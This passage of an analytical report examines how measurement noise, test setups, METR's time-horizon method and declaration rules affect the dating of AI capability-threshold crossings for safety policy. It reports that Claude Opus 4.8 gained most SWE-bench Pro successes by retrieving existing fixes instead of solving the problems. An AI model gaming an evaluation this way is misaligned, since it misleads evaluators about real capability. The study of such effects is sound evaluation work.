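Faulty environments can lower scores too. Seah and colleagues searched the records of failed Intercode attempts for signs of problems such as missing files and unavailable services, and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A stronger model might have worked around many of these problems, so the percentages do not measure how many attempts would otherwise have succeeded. But in one task the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

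Sometimes an evaluator can't run every item. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. The missing 23 problems could change a score on the full set by up to 4.6 points, or 0.8 months at the invented test's pace near 50%.

A permissive environment has the opposite effect. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving an existing fix rather than working one out. When the company sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the threshold concerns the ability to solve new problems, a test in the original environment would date the crossing too early.

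### Any reasonable setup or the best one

How an evaluator should treat these differences depends on what the threshold means. If it names one exact setup, the choice adds no error. If it allows any reasonable setup, the evaluator's choice is one of many acceptable ones, and it adds a third part to the variance. With J setups and K runs per item under each:

variance of the score = V/n + R/(nJK) + S/J

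S is the variance of the model's overall success rate across setups. V, R and n mean the same as before. Adding items or runs doesn't change the S/J term, so only testing with more setups reduces it.

Suppose scores vary across reasonable setups with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is small compared with the gaps above. The next table gives the spread in crossing dates for a 50% threshold, assuming one run per item under each setup and equal values of V and R.

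| Items | No setup error (months) | One setup (months) | Four setups (months) | Ten setups (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Setup error hardly matters with 50 items, where most of the benefit of extra setups comes from the extra runs, but with 1,000 items it more than doubles the spread in the estimated crossing date. Even an unlimited number of items would leave a spread of 2.0 months if the evaluator used only one setup.

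The formula describes effects that raise or lower the whole score. A small wording change may help on some items and hurt on others, and these effects average out as the number of items grows. Romanou and colleagues found that differences between versions of the same question made up more than a quarter of the variance in single results for the commercial models, and about half for most of the open ones. Much of this variation cancels across items, so these shares are not estimates of S. They also include run-to-run error, since each version was run only once.

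If the threshold concerns the best achievable performance, including weak setups in an average makes the score too low and the date too late. Devstral-2 averaged 49.2% over the two scaffolds, just short of a 50% threshold, but scored 63.5% with the better one. Averaging over more weak setups does not remove this bias. This interpretation fits most thresholds for dangerous capabilities, because they concern what a model can do and an attacker can choose the best scaffold.

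Taking the highest score from several setups tends to overstate performance, because part of that score is luck. Suppose an evaluator tries five equally good setups on the 50-item test, with run-to-run error of 5 points in each score. The highest of the five will be about 5.8 points too high on average, which makes the crossing appear a month early. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using one batch of runs to choose the setup and a new batch to score it.

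Evaluators cannot be sure they have found the best setup, so a model may score below the threshold only because they have not found the right scaffold. Someone may also build a better scaffold months after the model's release and show that the crossing happened earlier than previously thought.

### A constant setup and a changed one

Suppose a setup lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount, d. The frontier's log-odds on the invented test become r(t − 6) − d, where t is the month. They still rise by r a month, but the score reaches every threshold d/r months late, and this delay can't be detected from the scores alone. If d is 0.24, which lowers a score near 50% by 6 points, the 50% crossing moves from month 6 to month 7.

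Cursor's results show what such a shift might look like. In the restricted environment, Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, lost 20.7 points, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. The losses are almost identical in log-odds, and each corresponds to 4.0 months on the invented test's curve. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but these results show why an analyst should compare setup effects in log-odds rather than points.

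The effect of a token budget probably varies between models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. A fixed budget can therefore understate what models can do by a growing amount as newer ones are released. Suppose it doesn't affect the score on the invented test at month 0 but lowers it by 12 points at month 12. The line through those two scores is 23% less steep than the true one and reaches 50% at month 7.8 instead of month 6. Dates projected beyond month 12 from this line would be late by even more.

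A change of setup partway through a series can create a false crossing or hide a real one. Suppose two successive models would both score 47% with the old setup, but the evaluator tests the second with a new setup that adds 6 points. The scores are 47% and 53%, which looks like a month of progress across a 50% threshold, although the models are equally capable. If the second model is instead 6 points better but the new setup lowers scores by 6 points, both models score 47% and the crossing is missed.

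The change also distorts the estimated pace of progress. Suppose the invented test has models from months 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the evaluator adopts the better setup for the last two. The fitted line is then 10% too steep. Its projected date for 95% is month 17.2, which is earlier than the true date with either the old setup (month 18.7) or the new one (month 17.7).

METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect could have had a similar effect, because it lowered GPT-4o's estimated horizon much more than Opus 4.5's. Between these two models, the horizon doubled 5.0 times in the Vivaria results and 5.5 times in the Inspect results, so the pace is about 10% faster with Inspect. METR changed its task set at the same time, but it could separate the two effects because it had run the same tasks on both systems.

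Popular benchmarks change often. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced changes to 28 tasks, and several tasks that no model had solved became solvable. Scores rose most on tasks where models had failed because of outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions. Version 4.0 later gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach, and changed the memory and processor limits.

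Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show what evaluators must redo after a change. New prompts, tools or resource limits require them to rerun every model, while a correction to the grader only requires them to regrade the old answers. Rerunning old models is the safest way to keep a series comparable, but developers eventually withdraw those models. If at least a few models have scores from both setups, an analyst can estimate the difference and adjust the older results, though any error in that estimate then affects every date that depends on the adjusted results.

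## Crossing dates in METR's time-horizon data

METR's time horizons are the fullest public record of capability scores with confidence intervals. For most models, the 95% interval covers one and a half to two doublings of the horizon. The trend is one doubling every 131 days, so the possible dates for crossing a threshold span six to nine months. For the strongest models, the span has exceeded fifteen months.

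### From runs to a horizon

METR first assigns each task a length. Skilled professionals make timed attempts, typically about four per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would on an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

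A model then attempts each task several times, and a scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR fits a separate curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the task length, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

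The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It does so by maximizing this sum over all tasks:

Σ w × (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p))

S is the share of runs that succeeded, p is the chance of success according to the curve, and w is the task's weight. METR's tasks belong to 79 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and w is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. Each task in a family of 16 therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

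The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.59. This slope is shallow enough that the curve still predicts a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, and no task in the suite is longer than that.

The error in the logarithm of the horizon is the error in log-odds divided by the slope β, so a shallow slope magnifies errors just as a slow pace does. If Opus 4.6's measured success rate on tasks near its horizon is 10 percentage points too high and the slope is held fixed, its estimated horizon is about twice as long as it should be, and the estimated crossing is 129 days early. On the invented test, the same error near a score of 50% would make the estimated crossing only 1.8 months early.

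### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the construction of a new suite by drawing repeatedly from the old one:

1. Draw as many families as the suite contains, with replacement, so that some families appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each of those families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each of those tasks, draw runs in the same way.
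4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.

The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over many repetitions. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that reproducing the whole analysis takes around 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the intervals.

The result indicates how much the horizon might differ with another suite of the same kind, so its target is the wider population of tasks. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The trend reaches those two values 117 days apart.

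METR's later estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Suppose the threshold is also 320 minutes. If the model's true horizon was 170 minutes, the frontier was still 0.9 doublings below the threshold when the model came out in November 2025, and crossed it about 120 days later. If the true horizon was 729 minutes, the frontier had crossed the threshold about 156 days before the release. The crossing could therefore have happened at any time from June 2025 to March 2026, a spread of 275 days.

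This is about nine months, almost twice the 4.8 months for the invented test, even though METR's suite has more than four times as many tasks. METR's tasks take people from a second to more than 20 hours, and tasks much shorter or longer than a model's horizon provide little information about where it lies.

### Seventy-three new tasks

METR's later estimate for Opus 4.5 comes from the larger task suite it introduced in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table gives 95% intervals for five models on both suites and converts them to dates using a doubling time of 131 days.

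| Model | Interval, 170 tasks (minutes) | Interval, 228 tasks (minutes) | Date spread, 170 tasks (days) | Date spread, 228 tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.5 to 10.3 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 268 | 276 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 to 94 | 32 to 106 | 229 | 226 |
| o3 | 48 to 165 | 74 to 201 | 233 | 189 |
| GPT-5 | 68 to 281 | 117 to 480 | 268 | 267 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 to 1,268 | 170 to 729 | 462 | 275 |

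Under the square-root rule, increasing a suite from 170 tasks to 228 should narrow every interval by about 14%. Opus 4.5's interval narrowed by 40%, while GPT-5's hardly changed. Opus 4.5's narrowed so much because of the new long tasks. The old suite had few tasks that it regularly failed, and so gave little evidence for an upper limit on its time horizon. New tasks help to date a crossing mainly if their difficulty is close to the threshold.

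Some estimates changed by the equivalent of months of progress. GPT-5's horizon rose by the equivalent of 83 days, from 138 minutes to 214. The horizon of a later version of GPT-4 fell by the equivalent of 162 days, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which is below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance in the runs, and only a small share to its new evaluation software. Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, but this is a weak test of the method because 155 of the 228 tasks, some of them revised, came from the old suite.

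The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) to 131 days. METR's estimates for the same frontier models had gone down for the older ones and up for the newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. The first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 were 5.7 doublings apart on the old suite and 6.5 on the new one.

The new doubling time lies just inside the old interval, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR replaced less than a third of them. METR concludes that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it considers a natural result of enlarging a suite without rigid selection criteria. The doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for pre-2023 models.

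The conversion from a horizon interval to a range of dates also depends on the assumed pace of growth. Opus 4.5's interval on the new suite corresponds to 275 days at the new pace, 347 days at the old pace, and 186 days at the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024. An analyst who reports a date spread therefore has to specify which trend they used.

### Near the top of the suite

The gain for the strongest models lasted less than a month. On February 20, METR published its result for Opus 4.6, with an interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The date spread for Opus 4.6 is 477 days, slightly more than for Opus 4.5 on the old suite.

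The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. On the trend, 8 and 20 hours are 173 days apart.

Results for other models can narrow the range of dates. Taken alone, Opus 4.6's interval implies that the frontier crossed a 12-hour horizon between 322 days before the model's release, in spring 2025, and 154 days after it. But Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, has an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours in METR's corrected data, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The frontier therefore probably didn't cross 12 hours before Opus 4.5's release, which narrows the range to about 230 days.

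METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. A result in that range is still evidence that a model has passed a lower threshold, such as eight hours, but it is poor evidence about whether the horizon is 20 hours or 60, which are 208 days apart.

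METR then added no models to this record until at least early October. Kinniment and colleagues published the next measurement on November 20, using an updated set of tasks. The additions include more open-ended tasks and some estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

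A 40-hour threshold could hardly have been dated with the old suite, whose longest tasks take 30 hours. The faster pace also means that the same measurement error creates less uncertainty about the crossing date. An interval that extends a factor of two in each direction spans two doublings, or 7.2 months at the November pace and 8.6 months at 131 days per doubling. But people rarely attempt very long tasks under timed conditions. Even in the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so its longest horizons depend heavily on estimated task lengths.

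### Checks on the analysis

The bootstrap varies the tasks and runs but always fits the same kind of curve to the same task lengths. In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR examined how much the horizons depend on these and other choices. One choice, a penalty on steep slopes in the fitting software, was a mistake that METR corrected on March 3. It had made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to 42 days of growth. The 131-day doubling time was estimated before the correction, so the corrected trend is probably a little slower.

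The shape of the curve has a larger effect on the estimated horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If a model succeeds on 90% of a group of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the extra failures are so improbable under that curve that fitting them makes the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so failures on easy tasks can increase the estimated horizon.

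Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. On the trend in time horizons, that drop would make the model look 54 days less advanced.

He then compared curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it implies a horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. METR's published value is 12 hours, which the trend reaches 68 days later. Other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

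Another check used only the private tasks, whose text and solutions METR has not published. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% in either direction for most models, but lowered it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Training on the public tasks could cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. Barry suspects that a few tasks account for most of the drop. Opus 4.6 is especially good at making programs faster or more accurate, which is what the RE-Bench tasks require.

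Barry was least certain about errors in the task lengths. He estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated, so a model that solves them appears to have a longer horizon than it does.

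Capping task lengths at eight hours reduced recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry also used SIMEX, which adds increasing amounts of random error to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. The adjustment is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Delay in the estimated crossing (days) |
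|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty on steep slopes | up to 20% shorter for recent models | up to 42 |
| Use another reasonable curve | up to 35% shorter for recent models | up to 81 |
| Use private tasks only | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | 97 |
| Limit task lengths to eight hours | 10% to 15% shorter for recent models | 20 to 31 |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 36% shorter for Opus 4.6 | 85 |
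| Use private tasks only and adjust for errors in task lengths | 55% shorter for Opus 4.6 | 153 |

The delays can't be added together, because some of the changes correct for the same problem. Barry found that reasonable choices generally stay within METR's intervals and considered task selection a larger source of uncertainty. But most of the changes make the crossing later, and the combination in the last row gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of its interval. An analyst who treats the published horizon as the center of the plausible range will probably date a recent crossing too early.

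Counting failed human attempts would shift the crossing dates in the other direction. METR's task lengths ignore these attempts, even though someone who gives up after ten hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included them and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%, which would make crossings 47 to 73 days earlier. Kwa defends leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. The right adjustment depends on how many failures were of this kind, and is probably smaller than 28% to 47%.

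### Flat stretches in difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis relaxes a different assumption, that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for models by the same amount. They used one flexible curve for all the models. Barry had tried a separate flexible curve for each model, but these did not predict results better. Sharing one curve provides much more data to determine its shape. The new method predicted results on unseen task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve of their measures.

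The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes affects the crossing date of any threshold in that range. METR's straight line puts the 3-minute and 30-minute crossings 3.3 doublings apart, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling, whereas the flexible curve puts them much closer together. The date of a 10-minute crossing, for instance, depends substantially on which curve the analyst uses.

The underlying trend in ability is much less affected. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't refer to human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match), and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's straight line seems to track general ability on the suite well, but its conversion of that ability into minutes is wrong in places. An analyst could avoid the conversion by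 setting the threshold on the ability score, though a policymaker would find that harder to interpret than a number of hours.

No current frontier model has a horizon under 30 minutes, so the known flat stretch in difficulty affects only past crossings. But difficulty may not keep rising steadily on longer tasks. If it stays flat between, say, 40 and 160 hours, models will pass through that range quickly, and if it rises unusually steeply, they will take longer than METR's trend suggests. Analysts can find out only by testing models on tasks of those lengths.

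### Two models on the same tasks

The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap for most of their width, but METR can compare the two models more precisely than this overlap suggests. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so each interval includes the full uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite. Because both models attempted the same tasks, much of this error cancels in a comparison, as Miller showed for test scores.

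On the larger suite, Opus 4.5's horizon is 0.58 doublings longer than GPT-5's, a lead of 76 days. The 95% margin on this lead would be ±192 days if the errors in the two horizons were independent, ±136 days if their correlation were 0.5, and ±86 days if it were 0.8. METR hasn't published the correlation, but Kwa describes the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller", which suggests that it is moderate. He also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, a difference of 16 days on the trend.

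The intervals also overstate how much a horizon would change if METR repeated its runs on the same 228 tasks. The new results would differ only by chance, and METR's runs of the same task usually agree with each other.

Shared errors make it harder to date the crossing of a fixed threshold, because they do not average out over models. Suppose 11 frontier models each have an interval of 2.1 doublings, like Opus 4.5's. If their errors were independent, averaging over the models would reduce the date spread from 275 days to 83. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the spread would be 203 days, and at 0.8 it would be 249. A long record of models therefore improves the estimate of the pace much more than the estimate of a particular crossing date.

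The correlation is probably strongest between models of similar ability, because their horizons depend on similar tasks. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take people minutes, and Opus 4.5's on tasks that take hours. If the short tasks are too hard for their length and the long ones too easy, the errors change the trend's slope instead of shifting the whole line. The change from 170 tasks to 228 altered the slope in this way, and with it the doubling time.

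### What the intervals leave out

METR treats the human time for each task as exact when it calculates its intervals. When ErnestScribbler included the random uncertainty in those times, the intervals for the horizons became only 14% wider. A systematic error would matter more. If the people METR timed were all slower, or all faster, than the experts a threshold refers to, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 and the crossing date would move by 157 days. The doubling time would be almost unaffected. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

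METR may overestimate how long its tasks take an expert, because the skilled professionals it hires are new to the task. An engineer who already knows the software would be faster. The crossing date for a threshold of "eight hours of expert work" therefore depends on which kind of expert is meant, and METR can't resolve this by testing more models.

Tasks of the same length also differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold because it neglects this variation. Moss estimates that correcting this would move projected dates by about a year at most.

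It is unclear how much of this criticism applies. METR fits its curves to all of a model's successes and failures, so the difficult tasks already lower the fitted success rates. Barry's alternative curves also move the 80% horizon in the opposite direction, raising it by up to 100% for recent models. The dispute makes an 80% threshold harder to date than a 50% one, even though a developer who cares about reliability might prefer the 80% threshold.

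The bootstrap can only draw from the kinds of task that METR included, which are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa notes that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At 131 days per doubling, that gap would delay a crossing by about two years or more. The difference would affect a government that used METR's trend to date a threshold for office work in general, although it has little to do with measurement noise.

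METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both abilities are relevant to automating AI research. If a threshold requires them, a crossing date based on METR's software tasks would probably be too early, and the published intervals don't measure by how much.

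## Declaring a crossing from noisy scores

The recorded date of a crossing depends on the rule evaluators use to decide when noisy scores are enough to declare it. On the invented test, three reasonable rules applied to the same models give dates up to 4.6 months apart.

### Three rules and their dates

Suppose the threshold is 50%, the test has 50 items, and each model attempts each item once. Evaluators could use any of these rules:

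- Under the upper-end rule, they declare a crossing when the upper end of a model's 95% interval reaches 50%, because the test can no longer rule a crossing out. The model has to solve 19 items.
- Under the point-estimate rule, they declare a crossing when the score itself reaches 50%, which takes 25 items.
- Under the lower-end rule, they wait until the lower end of the interval reaches 50%, which takes 32 items.

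The next table shows how likely each rule is to declare a crossing after a test of one model.

| True score | Upper-end rule | Point-estimate rule | Lower-end rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 66% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | 56% | 3% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 94% | 34% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 86% |

The frontier's true score reaches 38% (19 of 50) at month 3.9, 50% at month 6 and 64% (32 of 50) at month 8.5. The 4.6-month gap between the outer rules is close to the 4.8-month date spread because both come from the width of the same interval. Adding items shrinks both in the same way.

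Developers don't always allow for measurement error when they set thresholds. One developer's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes no margin for it and commits the company to dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) used both ends of the interval to judge whether the best of 28 models knew Australian clinical rules well enough. The model fails if its whole interval is below the threshold and passes if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, more questions are needed. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so it neither passed nor failed at the 95% threshold or at the original 90%. If the model kept that score, Epstein would need about 350 questions instead of 142 to show that it falls short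 of 95%.

On the invented test, this kind of rule would typically give no verdict between months 3.9 and 8.5. That is a fair description of the evidence, but a developer still has to decide which safeguards to use in those months.

The best choice depends on what each mistake costs. If P is the probability that a model has crossed, declaring a crossing is the cheaper option when:

P × cost of a missed crossing > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

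If every true score was equally plausible before the test, the upper-end rule amounts to declaring a crossing once P reaches about 2.5%. That makes sense if a missed crossing is 39 times as bad as a false alarm (97.5/2.5). The point-estimate rule makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad, and the lower-end rule makes sense if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed crossing. The lower-end rule is therefore hard to defend for safeguards against mass-casualty weapons, but it might suit a government that wants to accuse a company of breaking an agreed limit.

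*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how much testing a developer needs before releasing a model. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The developer then needs at least 915 samples if the harm rate is one in a hundred, and 92,097 if it is one in ten thousand.

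### Many models, many chances

So far we have applied each rule to one model at a time, but a record of the first crossing comes from a series of models. Suppose a new model comes out every month from month 0, each with a true score on the curve, and evaluators test each one on 50 fresh items. If the scores had no noise, they would put the first crossing at month 6.

| Rule | Average recorded date | Recorded before month 6 | Recorded at month 6 | Recorded after month 6 |
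|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-end | month 3.8 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Point-estimate | month 6.0 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Lower-end | month 8.4 | 0.4% | 3% | 96% |

On average, the upper-end rule brings in safeguards 2.2 months before they are required, and the lower-end rule brings them in 2.4 months late. The point-estimate rule is right on average but often wrong in individual cases. The models from months 2, 3, 4 and 5 have chances of 0.1%, 1%, 7% and 25% of solving at least 25 items by luck. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 × 0.989 × 0.932 × 0.751, or 69%, which leaves a 31% chance of recording the crossing too early.

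More frequent releases make it more likely that the crossing is recorded too early. Before the true crossing, one score that reaches the threshold by luck sets the date, while an unluckily low score has no effect because the evaluators go on to test the next model. With monthly releases, the chance that models from month 6 onwards score below the threshold happens to balance this effect. With four evenly spaced releases a month, the chance of an early record under the point-estimate rule rises to about 91%, and the recorded date is 1.1 months too early on average.

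Even the lower-end rule eventually fails if enough models stay close to the threshold. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, study a similar problem, in which developers keep updating an AI system that analyzes data and check each version before using it. If each unsuitable version has a chance η of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of G versions passes is:

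1 − (1 − η)^G

The chance of a false declaration approaches 100% as the number of models grows. If progress on the invented test stalled just below 50%, each new model would have about a 3% chance of triggering the lower-end rule. After twelve models, the chance of at least one false declaration would be 33%.

Sun and colleagues solve this by fixing a total error budget and giving each new version a smaller share, in proportion to 1/r² for version number r. This delays the declaration. With a total budget of 2.5%, the tenth model on the invented test would have to solve 39 of 50 items, a score the frontier reaches 5.5 months after the true crossing, compared with 2.5 months for the ordinary lower-end rule. The method also needs new test data for every version. Sun and colleagues can easily simulate theirs, but new data is hard to get when experts have to write items about weapons.

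Taking the top score from several models adds a related bias, because the leader is probably both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this "winner's curse" for 14 benchmarks and lowers the leader's score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. A one-point change shifts the crossing date by only about five days near the middle of the invented test's curve. Private tests have the same bias, because it comes from sampling error rather than from training on the test.

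Developers can add to the bias by testing several versions of one model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few favored companies tried many private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published only the best result. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots from training and often reported the highest score among them on dangerous-capability tests. The company calls this conservative, which is fair for a decision about safeguards. But if the snapshots are about equally capable, the highest score is partly luck, and a crossing date based on it will tend to be too early.

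### When errors move together

The calculations for successive models assumed fresh items each time. Evaluators normally reuse the same items, which makes the models' errors move together.

In the extreme case, runs add no error and each item has a date after which every new model solves it, so scores never fall from one model to the next. An early record is then possible only if the last model before month 6 scores at least 50%, and earlier models add no further chances. The chance of an early record falls from 31% to 25% with monthly releases, and from 91% to just under half with four releases a month. Real tests lie in between, because run-to-run error is still independent.

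The drawback of shared items is that later scores do little to correct a mistake. If a model crosses the threshold because the questions happened to be easy, the next model benefits from the same questions and appears to confirm the false crossing. On fresh items, the next model would often score below the threshold, which should make the evaluators suspicious.

Whether checks are independent also matters when evaluators keep adding items to a single model's test until they get a verdict. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a researcher who compares two groups with no real difference and checks for a significant result 100 times as data come in. If the checks were independent, the usual 5% standard would produce at least one false positive 99.4% of the time. The simulated rate was 37.6%, because each check reused all the earlier data.

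That is still far above 5%. Another simulation, in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), stops as soon as the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval rises above zero. It produced false positives 16.38% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check. Epstein acknowledges the same weakness in the AusClinBench rule, which calls for more questions after an unclear result but sets no maximum. Evaluators who add items in stages need wider intervals designed for repeated checks, which take longer to clear a threshold.

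### Gaps between releases

Even perfect scores can't always determine the day of a crossing. If one model is below the threshold and the next is above it, the scores establish only the day the public could first use a model with the ability, not when a developer first had such a model or could have built one.

Not every release helps to narrow the gap. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, released on May 28, did not advance the company's capability frontier, but that Claude Mythos 5, released on June 9, did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, reports that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5. Even with perfect scores for all four models, an analyst could therefore date a crossing by Mythos 5 only to a window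 of about two months.

If frontier models come out three months apart, the window between releases is wider than the date spread of the invented test, which is 2.4 months with 200 items and 1.1 months with 1,000. Adding items then does little to narrow the date, although it can still help establish which release was the first above the threshold.

Developers can narrow the window for their own models. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, more than five weeks before the announcement. It also tests snapshots during training, which could show roughly when an ability appeared. Outsiders usually see only the final scores, so they would need the developer to publish dated results for the snapshots.

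### Precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections, but it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

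This applies the upper-end rule to expert judgment as well as scores. Before the release, Anthropic had decided to protect its next leading model this way even if the tests were inconclusive. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice with them. It also kept the option of returning to the older safeguards if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

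In the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a commenter asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it treated as if it had. The distinction matters a great deal for dating the crossing, because May 2025 is when Anthropic adopted the safeguards, and the crossing itself may have come earlier, later or with a different model.

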